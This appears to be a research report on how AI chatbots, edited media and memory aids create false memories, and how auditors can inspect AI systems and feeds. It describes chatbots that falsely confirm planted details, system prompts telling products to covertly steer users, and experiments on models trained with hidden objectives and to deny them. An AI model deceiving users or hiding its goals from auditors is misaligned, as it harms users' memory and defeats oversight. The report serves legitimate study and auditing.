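In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, applied the procedure to chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned 50 to each of four conditions. The control group took the memory test without an interview. A second group first answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had walked. A third group got the same questions from a scripted "AI police chatbot", and the fourth got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on each answer. Everyone took the test the same day, and nearly everyone repeated it a week later.

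| Condition | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. Fifty people answered five critical questions each, so 36.4% means 91 false answers out of 250. Nearly everyone could have accepted one or two false details, or a third of the group could have accepted almost all of them. Flam's Bloomberg column, *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, appears to treat the figure as a share of people when it reports that about a third of the misled participants remembered the robbers arriving by car.

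The false memories induced by the generative chatbot did not fade over the week, but the gap between the chatbot group and the control group narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group had more false memories by then. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the control group came to confuse the video with their own imagination. The first test may also have misled them by introducing false details, for example through a question about whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. Testing half of each group only after a week would show how much the first test contributed.

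The paper also reports that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.475 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. Part of this increase reflects the larger number of false memories. Any answer that counts as a false memory scores at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros for people who had no false memories.

The main limit on the result is that the researchers told the chatbot to describe an answer as consistent with the evidence if it matched either the truth or the planted falsehood, and to tell people who contradicted the falsehood that the evidence was against them. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported seeing it.

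The generative chatbot produced 9.6 points more false memories than the scripted one. That difference is the effect of adding false confirmation to misleading questions. The experiment did not include a generative chatbot instructed to be accurate, or a human interviewer giving the same false feedback, who might have caused as many false memories. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* suggests that a language model is not necessarily a bad interviewer. Researchers showed a video to 78 children aged six to eight, then asked about half of them questions written by ChatGPT, while human interviewers questioned the rest. ChatGPT's questions drew less false information overall, but there were fewer of them, and the amount of false information per question did not differ.

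### Edited photographs, misleading summaries and shared writing

Two later experiments by overlapping teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) extended this work beyond interviews. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same photographs, the same photographs with 12 altered by AI, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the altered versions. The alterations included a changed facial expression, an added military vehicle and a glacier that was no longer melting. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

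On the 12 critical photographs, the control group gave false answers to 18.9% of questions, compared with 31.4% after altered photographs and 38.7% after videos of altered photographs. The rate after videos of the unaltered photographs was 23.7%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the control. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 photographs that nobody had altered, which suggests that the alterations caused the effect and makes it unlikely that one group had worse memories. Every group saw the second set under an "AI-enhanced" label, so the label did not prevent the effect. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it cannot show whether the label reduced the effect.

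The other experiment is closer to everyday use of a chatbot. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then do nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot, which mixed false details into accurate ones, produced the most false memories. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than doing nothing further, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that summaries are safe, because each group had only 36 people. By the formula in the previous section, an effect would have to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detection. Hedrih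 also reports that the misleading chatbot left people less confident in what they recalled, whereas false memories in the photograph experiment came with more confidence, so a user's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a system has misled her.

No independent team appears to have replicated any of the three MIT experiments. Chan and colleagues have published their data, code and materials, so replicating the witness interviews would be inexpensive.

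In all three studies, the researchers planted falsehoods. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found memory errors without any deception. 184 people produced ideas and developed them into text, sometimes with an AI chatbot and sometimes alone, and later tried to remember the source of each idea and text. Any use of AI made them worse at this. They did worst when the idea was their own and the wording came from AI, or the reverse. The resident who wrote her letter with an assistant was in a similar position. She might remember every sentence correctly and still be wrong about which arguments had been hers. If she thought they were all hers, she would have less reason to check them.

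Nobody yet knows how many false memories ordinary products cause. The number depends on how many details a person takes from a product, how often those details are wrong, and how often she adopts a wrong detail that she would otherwise have got right. In an invented example, a user reads 100 details a day about her own past, 1 in 200 is wrong, and she adopts 15% of the wrong ones. She would gain about 27 false memories a year. The MIT experiments estimate only the last of these quantities, and only for strangers' photographs, unfamiliar news and a filmed robbery. None followed people for longer than a week. People may resist false details about their own lives better, or they may trust a familiar assistant more than a police chatbot they first used ten minutes earlier.

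### What protects or restores recall

The simplest protection is to record one's own account before hearing anyone else's. Police forces can use the Self-Administered Interview, written instructions and questions that let a witness give a full statement without an officer present. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed people a staged crime, after which some completed the interview by speaking or typing and others skipped it. Four days later everyone read a news report with misleading details, and three days after that they took a memory test. Those who had completed the interview remembered more detail. Speaking was quicker than typing and just as accurate.

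A chatbot can also take a witness's early account. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had 90 people witness an event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered short factual questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, a third answered a human interviewer, and the rest gave no account. In full interviews a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for the human interviewer group and 38.2 for the group that gave no early account. Errors did not rise significantly. According to the paper's text, the group that gave no early account invented the most details, but according to its table, the human interviewer group did. The same kind of software planted false memories in Chan and colleagues' experiment, but here it helped people remember correct details when it asked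 neutral questions and did not comment on the answers.

People who remember more may still be open to suggestion, and ChatCharlie's users were not exposed to misleading information, so their results don't show whether it helps people resist it. Studies of other memory tasks conflict on this question. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who had completed the Self-Administered Interview were less susceptible to misleading information afterwards. But in 2009 the psychologist Jason Chan and two co-authors found that an ordinary memory test made people more likely to report misinformation they met later. One explanation is that a test tells people which details matter, so they pay more attention to those details in the false account. Whichever finding is right, a written account also gives people a record to check. If the resident had noted her opinion before opening the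 writing assistant, she could have looked it up a week later.

Warnings can help even after someone has encountered the misinformation. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, researchers told people that others' reports might contain errors and that they should rely on their own memory. Those people accepted fewer false details in recognition tests. Warnings work especially well when they reveal the real purpose of the experiment. Xie (2026) notes in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* that warnings reduce misinformation effects but rarely eliminate them. Xie also reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors heard false information from two computer-controlled jurors. The false information had a clearer effect on their memories than on their judgements of the case.

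Researchers have also reversed false memories of whole events. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2021) interviewed people three times about childhood events that their parents had supplied, some of them invented. By the third interview, people had false memories of 27% of the invented events under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion, which included guided imagery and encouragement to try harder. *Unringing the bell* describes how the team then tried to reverse these memories by reminding participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and by explaining that people reconstruct their memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly their levels at the first interview, and true memories were much less affected. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 5% remained.

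Reversing a false memory may not remove it completely. In the survey reported in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 28% of people had at least one vivid memory that they no longer believed, such as geese chasing them at a birthday party. They had believed it for nine years on average, and many still partly believed it.

None of these methods appears to have been tested on false memories induced by an AI system. A straightforward trial would repeat the witness-interview experiment and randomly assign people to write their own account first, receive a warning before the second test, undergo the reversal procedure, or do none of these. The results might differ from those with human sources. A warning that a witness lied gives people a reason to discard everything he said, but users who did the same with a mostly accurate assistant would lose a lot of correct information.

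### How to audit a recorder or a summary

*Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, warns that tools that help people record or recall their experiences can create false memories when they edit, delete or replace information. It names two such research systems, Memoro and DiaryMate. Memoro is a wearable assistant that listens to conversations and offers short reminders. Its developers tested it with 20 people in 2024 and reported that it increased participants' confidence in what they recalled, but the photograph experiment shows that confidence can rise when accuracy falls.

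An audit has to begin with the original record, because a plausible summary can still be wrong. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares an AI-written autobiography, scene by scene, with the documented record of the life it describes. For each of nine premises, the paper lists the dates on which a fixed search of the record found a match. Closer review reversed the result for one premise, so an auditor cannot rely on an automatic search alone.

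To test a wearable recorder, the auditor could check its summary of a meeting against the full audio and mark each detail as correct, altered or invented. She would also list important details that the summary leaves out, since omissions can mislead even when every statement in the summary is true. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports that language models tend to overgeneralise from their sources. It also cites a study in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out critical details.

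Comparing the summary with the record does not establish what happens to the user's memory. For that, the auditor needs an experiment. She could stage a residents' meeting about the street closure, record it, and randomly assign those present to one of three groups:

1. One group gets no summary.
2. Another reads the summary that the product wrote.
3. The last reads the same summary after the auditor has corrected it against the recording.

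A week later, everyone describes the meeting without help and answers questions about specific details. Comparing the last group with the first measures the benefit of an accurate aid, and comparing it with the second measures the harm from the product's errors. The auditor doesn't have to invent false details, because the test uses errors the product has already made. Nobody appears to have run such an audit on a commercial product.

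She should report correct and false details separately. In an invented example, people without a summary each recall 40 details correctly and 5 wrongly, and people with the product's summary each recall 60 correctly and 8 wrongly. Accuracy is almost the same in both groups, at 89% and 88%, and the product's users remember far more. But they also have three more false memories each, and one of those might be about who promised to pay for the traffic barriers.

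Half of each group could write their own account before reading the summary, to test whether doing so protects them from its mistakes. The auditor should also record whether people notice the mistakes. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers made three alterations to people's earlier answers and showed the answers back to them, and almost everyone caught at least one. Users who were too busy to take notes and only skim a long summary may be less likely to notice an error.

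Nobody can check a summary against the original audio if the product deletes the audio once it has written the summary. Similarly, nobody can check an edited photograph against the original if the phone keeps only the edited version. Deletion protects the privacy of the people recorded, who may never have agreed to be recorded. A company could keep the originals from volunteers for a limited time, with the consent of everyone present, and delete the rest.

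### Switching a memory implant on and off

Some experimental brain implants try to improve recall directly. Their designers can switch the system on and off many times in the same person, which is difficult to do with a chatbot. In a study by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), 25 people who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment learned lists of words. The researchers first recorded each person's brain activity and trained a model to predict from it whether the person would later recall a word. During later lists, the system stimulated the brain electrically whenever the model predicted that they were about to forget. This kind of system is called closed-loop because the brain activity it measures determines when it stimulates. Stimulating one region, the lateral temporal cortex, raised recall by 15% compared with lists learned without stimulation.

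That figure is a relative increase. Someone who normally recalls 30% of the words would recall about 34.5%. Small differences like this are hard to detect in a single patient. If she learned 300 words with the device on and 300 with it off, and each word were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either side, so researchers have to combine many sessions or many patients.

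An auditor also has to compare whole lists, not individual words. A closed-loop device stimulates the brain when it predicts that memory will fail, so the words studied during stimulation are the ones the patient was most likely to forget. Comparing them with other words on the same list could make a useful device look harmful. The auditor should instead have a computer choose at random which lists the device is active for, without telling the patient or whoever scores the answers. If the effects of stimulation outlast a list, the auditor also needs to leave pauses between lists, or the device will appear weaker than it is.

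Other trials use a similar comparison. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) modelled the firing patterns that accompanied successful memory in each patient's hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, and then stimulated it with those patterns. Short-term memory for images improved by 37%. In 2023 Michael Kahana and colleagues used a closed-loop device in people with brain injuries, and recall was 19% better on stimulated lists. Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns intended for particular categories of image. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. An auditor therefore has to report each patient's results as well as the average.

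These trials mainly measure whether people remember more of what they saw. An audit should also count false memories, because a device that made everything feel familiar would score well on a test containing only items the patient had seen. The audit could add pictures or words she never saw and check whether she claims to recognise more of them when the device is on.

For an outsider to check the result, the device's logs would need to contain:

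- the time of every item shown and every answer given;
- the model's prediction at each moment, and the version of the model;
- the random assignment of each list, and whether the device followed it;
- the place, strength and duration of each stimulation, including failed attempts;
- the moments during "off" lists when the device would have stimulated had it been on.

The last item lets the auditor compare similar moments with and without stimulation. Most of the list also applies to a recorder that offers reminders. Its maker could randomly withhold some reminders and log which ones.

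Medical-device regulators already require some of this evidence. In the United States, researchers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration and approval from an ethics board to test a high-risk implant. To sell one, a company usually has to provide clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. Once the implant is on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning of them. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places active implants in its highest risk class and requires clinical evidence, reports of serious incidents and continued monitoring after sale.

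Neither set of rules specifically requires companies to measure false recall, and incident reports are unlikely to reveal it, because a patient with a false memory does not know that she has anything to report. The rules also depend largely on whether a product is intended for a medical purpose. A company that sells an implant to treat memory loss has to prove that it works, but one that sells a wearable recorder as a convenience generally does not, even if the recorder's summaries change what far more people remember.

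## What can an auditor learn from each kind of access?

To test a memory implant, an auditor needs the device's logs and control over when it switches on. Auditors of chatbots and feeds rarely have either. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations of AI models rely on black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with two stronger kinds. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether hidden abilities resurface. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, source code and internal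 test results. The paper uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's workings, such as seeing the probability it gives to each possible next word.

Suppose an auditor suspects that the resident's writing assistant favours closing the street. With black-box access, she can type the openings of a thousand letters and count how many suggestions support each side. A clear imbalance would establish a slant, but an even count would not rule one out, because the assistant might favour closure only when a writer mentions children, and she cannot try every possible letter. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

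White-box access offers another way to look for the fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user has said she is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to her politics. Chatbots will seldom pass this test, because a model that can follow a conversation will usually encode what the user said about herself. But finding that information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to pander.

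With training records, the auditor might settle the question sooner. If they showed that the developer had trained the assistant on letters from a campaign for car-free streets, the auditor would have a likely source for the slant and would know which topics to test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Models trained on the same data, or with the same procedure, can behave very differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of what users will encounter. The paper compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. The tests are also easy to repeat, and they still work after the developer redesigns the model.

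But Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, because an auditor can't use it to learn about a developer's intentions or working practices. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in one of its News Feed objectives. The company's own data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective could have questioned it years earlier, though she would still have needed access to the running feed to measure its effect.

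The two papers differ mainly on how much further access an auditor should get by default. Casper and colleagues favour white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit needs to be rigorous. Cen and Alur would have the auditor define her question first and then request the evidence needed to answer it. Cen and Alur's approach suits audits of influence better, because much of the evidence must come from users rather than the model.

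### Logs and experiments inside the product

Logs, a form of outside-the-box access, record what a chatbot said to each user, or what a feed displayed and in what order. Another kind of access is the right to run a randomised test inside the product, in which the company's software assigns ordinary users to different versions.

Logs are especially useful for auditing feeds, because what a feed displays depends on the account's history. An auditor can create synthetic personas, invented users whose accounts she runs herself, and record what each one receives. But *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a common criticism of such audits. Ranking algorithms reflect users' past choices, so an auditor who doesn't account for real users' behaviour cannot conclude that the algorithm amplifies a particular kind of content.

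Exposure logs can also help an auditor estimate the effect of an update that has already happened. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), researchers compared the political content in users' feeds after three changes to the platform with a statistical prediction of what the feeds would otherwise have contained:

relative effect = (total observed − total predicted) / total predicted

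If the prediction were 1,000 political posts and users saw 800, the effect would be −20%. The researchers measured both the number of political posts and their share of the feed. In one case, the share shifted while the number barely changed. An auditor who looked only at the share might have concluded that users were seeing a different amount of politics. The method depends heavily on the prediction. If an election begins in the same week as the update, the auditor may mistake the election's effect for the update's.

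A randomised test avoids this problem because an election affects both groups. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes one such test, in which about two million Twitter users were randomly assigned a chronological feed. The comparison showed that the ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The test measured what people saw, and the researchers would also have had to survey them to learn whether their views changed.

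The table gives the least access that can answer each of the main questions about influence.

| Audit question | Least access needed | Test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system favour a side? | Black-box for a chatbot, exposure logs for a feed | Compare replies to matched requests, or compare what the feed displayed with what was available | Slants that appear only in untested situations |
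| Does it treat users differently? | Black-box, with synthetic personas | Change one fact about the user and keep everything else the same | How often real users meet the difference |
| Did the company instruct it to? | Outside-the-box: the system prompt and other settings in use | Read the instructions and compare behaviour with and without them | Whether the instructions change what users think |
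| Did training encourage it to? | Outside-the-box: the training objective and data | Look for rewards or examples that favour the behaviour | Whether the finished model learned it |
| Did people change? | Black-box, with recruited volunteers | Compare volunteers who use the system with a control group | Effects on ordinary users, which require a randomised test inside the product |
| Did a recent update alter the effect? | Black-box access to both versions, with recruited volunteers | Randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version | Effects on ordinary users, and slow effects |

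Companies often withdraw the old version of an AI system when they release a new one. An auditor who can no longer use the old version has to rely on logs or the company's own tests.

### Auditing system prompts

System prompts are the most readable part of a configuration, but companies usually hide them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*AISPA*, July 2026) audited prompts from 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents. They divided each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and labelled the relevant ones as protective or problematic for users. The labels cover eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy, and user agency and manipulation. One problematic instruction to a chatbot was to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking".

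A language model first proposed labels for each prompt, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the remaining labels and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed.

The audit produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones from 1,818 passages. The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, which doesn't match these counts. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, and only 21 had protective instructions on all eight dimensions. User agency and manipulation was the dimension on which the most products had problematic instructions, at 18.2%.

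Many of the problematic instructions on this dimension tell coding assistants and agents to act without asking for confirmation, so the 18.2% figure is not the share of products instructed to manipulate their users. Lin and colleagues also set aside 29 borderline passages from 15 products. One of these, an instruction never to end a conversation or suggest ending it, has more to do with influence than many of the instructions they counted. Their method also excludes instructions that define a product's basic function, and a companion or sales chatbot may get most of its influence from those.

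Comparisons between companies need similar care. Anthropic's products had the most protective instructions, averaging 62.3, but long prompts have more room for them. Anthropic also made the language model that proposed the first labels, so the model may have favoured its maker's wording. Human review reduces that risk, but annotators who start from a model's proposals may not notice everything it missed.

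All the prompts came from online collections of leaked or publicly disclosed text. A chatbot asked for its system prompt can invent one. The people who run these collections told Lin and colleagues that they guard against this by extracting each prompt in several separate chats and checking that the results agree. For 50 of the products, Lin and colleagues found a second version in another collection, and in 22 of these cases the two versions overlapped by more than 70%. Some versions differ because the company had updated its prompt. Products with well-protected prompts are probably missing from the sample, and any company may have changed its prompt since the leak.

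When a prompt is hidden and hasn't leaked, an auditor can try the same kind of extraction, but can't be sure the result is complete. If the developer also sells access to the underlying model, the auditor can send the same questions to the product and to the bare model. Differences would suggest that the product's configuration matters, but wouldn't identify the instruction responsible. Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts confidentially to independent auditors before release, but they haven't tested this. Google DeepMind's comparison of prompts with and without an instruction to manipulate suggests that even a complete prompt is poor evidence of how much a product influences people.

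### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Training can also give a model an objective that appears in none of its instructions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, even when users would not want the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send queries and read the replies, did not.

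This suggests that auditors with only black-box access can miss an objective that stronger access would reveal. But only one team had the weaker access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and data, and they searched the data as well as studying the model's internal activity, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each kind of access helped.

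*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to. Several of the behaviours concern influence, including flattery, emotional bonding and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent, rather than human teams, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

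With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The most useful addition, a black-box tool, raised this to 58.0%. The tool used a second language model to write many varied texts, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One white-box tool, designed to push the model towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

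These results may not contradict those of Marks and colleagues, because AuditBench didn't test access to training data, which may have been what the successful human teams needed most. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that AuditBench's AI investigator ignored or misinterpreted informative results from some tools, so a human expert might gain more from white-box access. A fair test would give several teams only the weights and several others only the data.

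AuditBench also shows that black-box access varies in what it lets an auditor do. Ordinary chat windows don't let a user write the first words of the model's reply or make the model continue raw text, and the three best tools all used one of these functions or a similar one. An auditor with black-box access should ask for them, though most of their advantage disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

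Before relying on an auditor's verdict, a regulator could test the auditor on models with known flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws in medical prediction models and gave an AI auditor both flawed and clean models without telling it which were which. The clean models are essential for detecting false alarms, because an auditor that reported a flaw in every model would find all the planted ones. A regulator could test auditors of influence the same way, using some slanted chatbots and some balanced ones.

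### Feed experiments with and without the company's help

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, it replaced the ranked feeds of consenting users with chronological ones for three months. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Another experiment showed users less content from like-minded sources, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that this had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

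In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the usual reading of the chronological-feed result. They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, during the experiment, and that these changes had reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. Random assignment still made the comparison fair, but the experiment compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed of those unusual months. The ordinary ranked feed might have had a larger effect. An auditor who works with a company therefore needs a record of every change to the product during the study, including changes to the control group's version.

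*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, that needed no help from the platform. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds, and a language model scored each political post on eight factors, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these factors down the feed. In the other, it added more of these posts, taken from other participants' feeds. Both experiments included three days of observation before the changes began and a control group whose feeds stayed in their original order.

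After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American polarisation, though they don't show that the shifts would last. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025, and Northeastern University also reports shifts of about 2 degrees in each direction.

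About 74% of participants reported no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so few probably guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers. But the participants had agreed to use X only in a web browser, and had feeds with at least 5% political content. The experiment is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but it tests a ranking that the researchers designed, so it doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm compared with no algorithm.

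Gauthier and colleagues measured that effect, also without the company's help. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds, so the study tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Turning the ranking algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither change significantly affected party identification or hostility towards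 the other party.

| Study | Who changed the feed | Participants and duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2020 collaboration, chronological feed | Meta | More than 20,000 users on each platform, three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The researchers, with a browser extension | 1,256 users, seven days of altered feeds | 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.48 colder with more |
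| Gauthier and colleagues | The participants, using X's own settings | 4,965 users, about seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when switched on, none detected when switched off |

Without company control, some participants ignored their assigned setting, which probably made the estimated effect on X too small. Where the researchers could observe the setting directly, about 89% had complied. If that rate applied to both groups, 89% of one group and 11% of the other used the ranked feed, a difference of 78 percentage points. Dividing the estimated effect of 0.12 standard deviations by 0.78 gives an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations on people who complied.

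The sample size could instead lead to an overestimate. The experiment that turned the algorithm on had about 600 people per group. By the formula given earlier, this gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the true effect is smaller, the chance of detecting it is lower, and statistically significant results tend to be overestimates. Controlling for people's earlier answers reduces the problem but may not remove it.

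Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts remain in the chronological feed. This could also explain why Meta found no effect when it turned ranking off for people who had used it for years. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of participants, may have been easier to influence than those who had kept the default. An experiment that gave new users one feed or the other from their first day could distinguish between these explanations, but only the platform could run it on a large scale.

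Auditors who work with the company get larger samples, reliable control of the feed on every device, and records of what people saw. Independent researchers give up much of this, but the company doesn't decide what they test. They still depend on the company, because it can block a browser extension or remove a setting they need.

### Privacy, secrecy and systems that change

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. The most serious is privacy, because logs can contain users' medical problems, family arguments and other confidences, often about people who never used the product. Even with names removed, the details of a conversation may identify the speaker, but removing more information can make an audit unreliable. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two systems, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage. They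 found that common methods of minimising and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the errors in a simple comparison between groups.

Many questions require only totals, which a company can protect with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise before release. If one user can change a count by at most 1, a standard version adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. When ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which would hardly affect a count of 1,000 troubling conversations but could make a count of 3 meaningless. To investigate rare harms or track how a person's beliefs changed, an auditor needs individual records, which she could examine in what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean room, an isolated environment that reduces the risk of exposure. Randomised tests inside a product also raise a question of consent,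 since ordinary users have not volunteered. Piccardi and colleagues obtained consent for their study, as did Gauthier and colleagues.

Trade secrets need different protection. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system. Casper and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, specific terms for each audit and rules against conflicts of interest, all of which financial auditors already use. They argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. Secrecy is a weaker argument for withholding system prompts, since anyone can already download dozens of leaked ones.

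A company's willingness to share information also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor must presume that a system complies with a standard until she can prove otherwise, the company benefits from disclosing as little as possible. If she presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has a reason to provide evidence. For a system that could influence millions of people, presuming noncompliance may be worth the extra burden on honest companies. But no finite set of queries can establish that a chatbot never slants its answers, so the standard would have to state how large a slant is acceptable.

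Security is the main objection to white-box access, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their tests on the weights but cannot copy them. The auditors could first develop the tests on a mock model, or they could work at the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. For example, some combinations of weights and activations could allow an outsider to reconstruct part of the model, so companies will sometimes have good reason to refuse a request. Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling such disputes.

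A company can replace a model, edit a prompt or adjust a ranking rule the day after an auditor publishes her report, and confidentiality agreements and secure rooms don't address this problem. The auditor should record the exact version and configuration she tested, and the company should tell her about later changes. She can repeat black-box tests after each update because they take few resources. She should also send some of the same requests from ordinary accounts, without warning the company, in case it gave her a different version from the one users get.

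To find out whether an update has changed the system's effect on people, the company could keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old version for a few weeks and survey both groups. It could not do this if the update fixed a serious harm, because users on the old version would continue to suffer it. An auditor would then have to compare logs from before and after the update, which would give a less certain answer.

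## Who may inspect these systems, and who can compel it?

Researchers at a company that runs a chatbot can test an update on its ordinary users whenever their managers agree. Anyone else needs an invitation from the company, or a contract or law that gives them access.

| Inspector | What they can demand | What they may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Whatever managers allow | What the company approves | The developer |
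| Auditors hired under a legal duty | What the law requires the company to provide | A report, which the company may have to release with confidential parts removed | The developer |
| Evaluators the developer invites | What the agreement grants | What the agreement allows, usually after redactions | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders |
| Government bodies | Documents, explanations and sometimes the model itself, if a law says so | Decisions and reports, without trade secrets | Mostly taxpayers |
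| Academic researchers | In the European Union (EU), some platform data; elsewhere, little | Their findings, with users' data protected | Universities and research funders |
| Journalists and civil society | In the EU, some public data for qualifying non-profits; otherwise only what any user can see | Anything they can lawfully print | Readers and donors |

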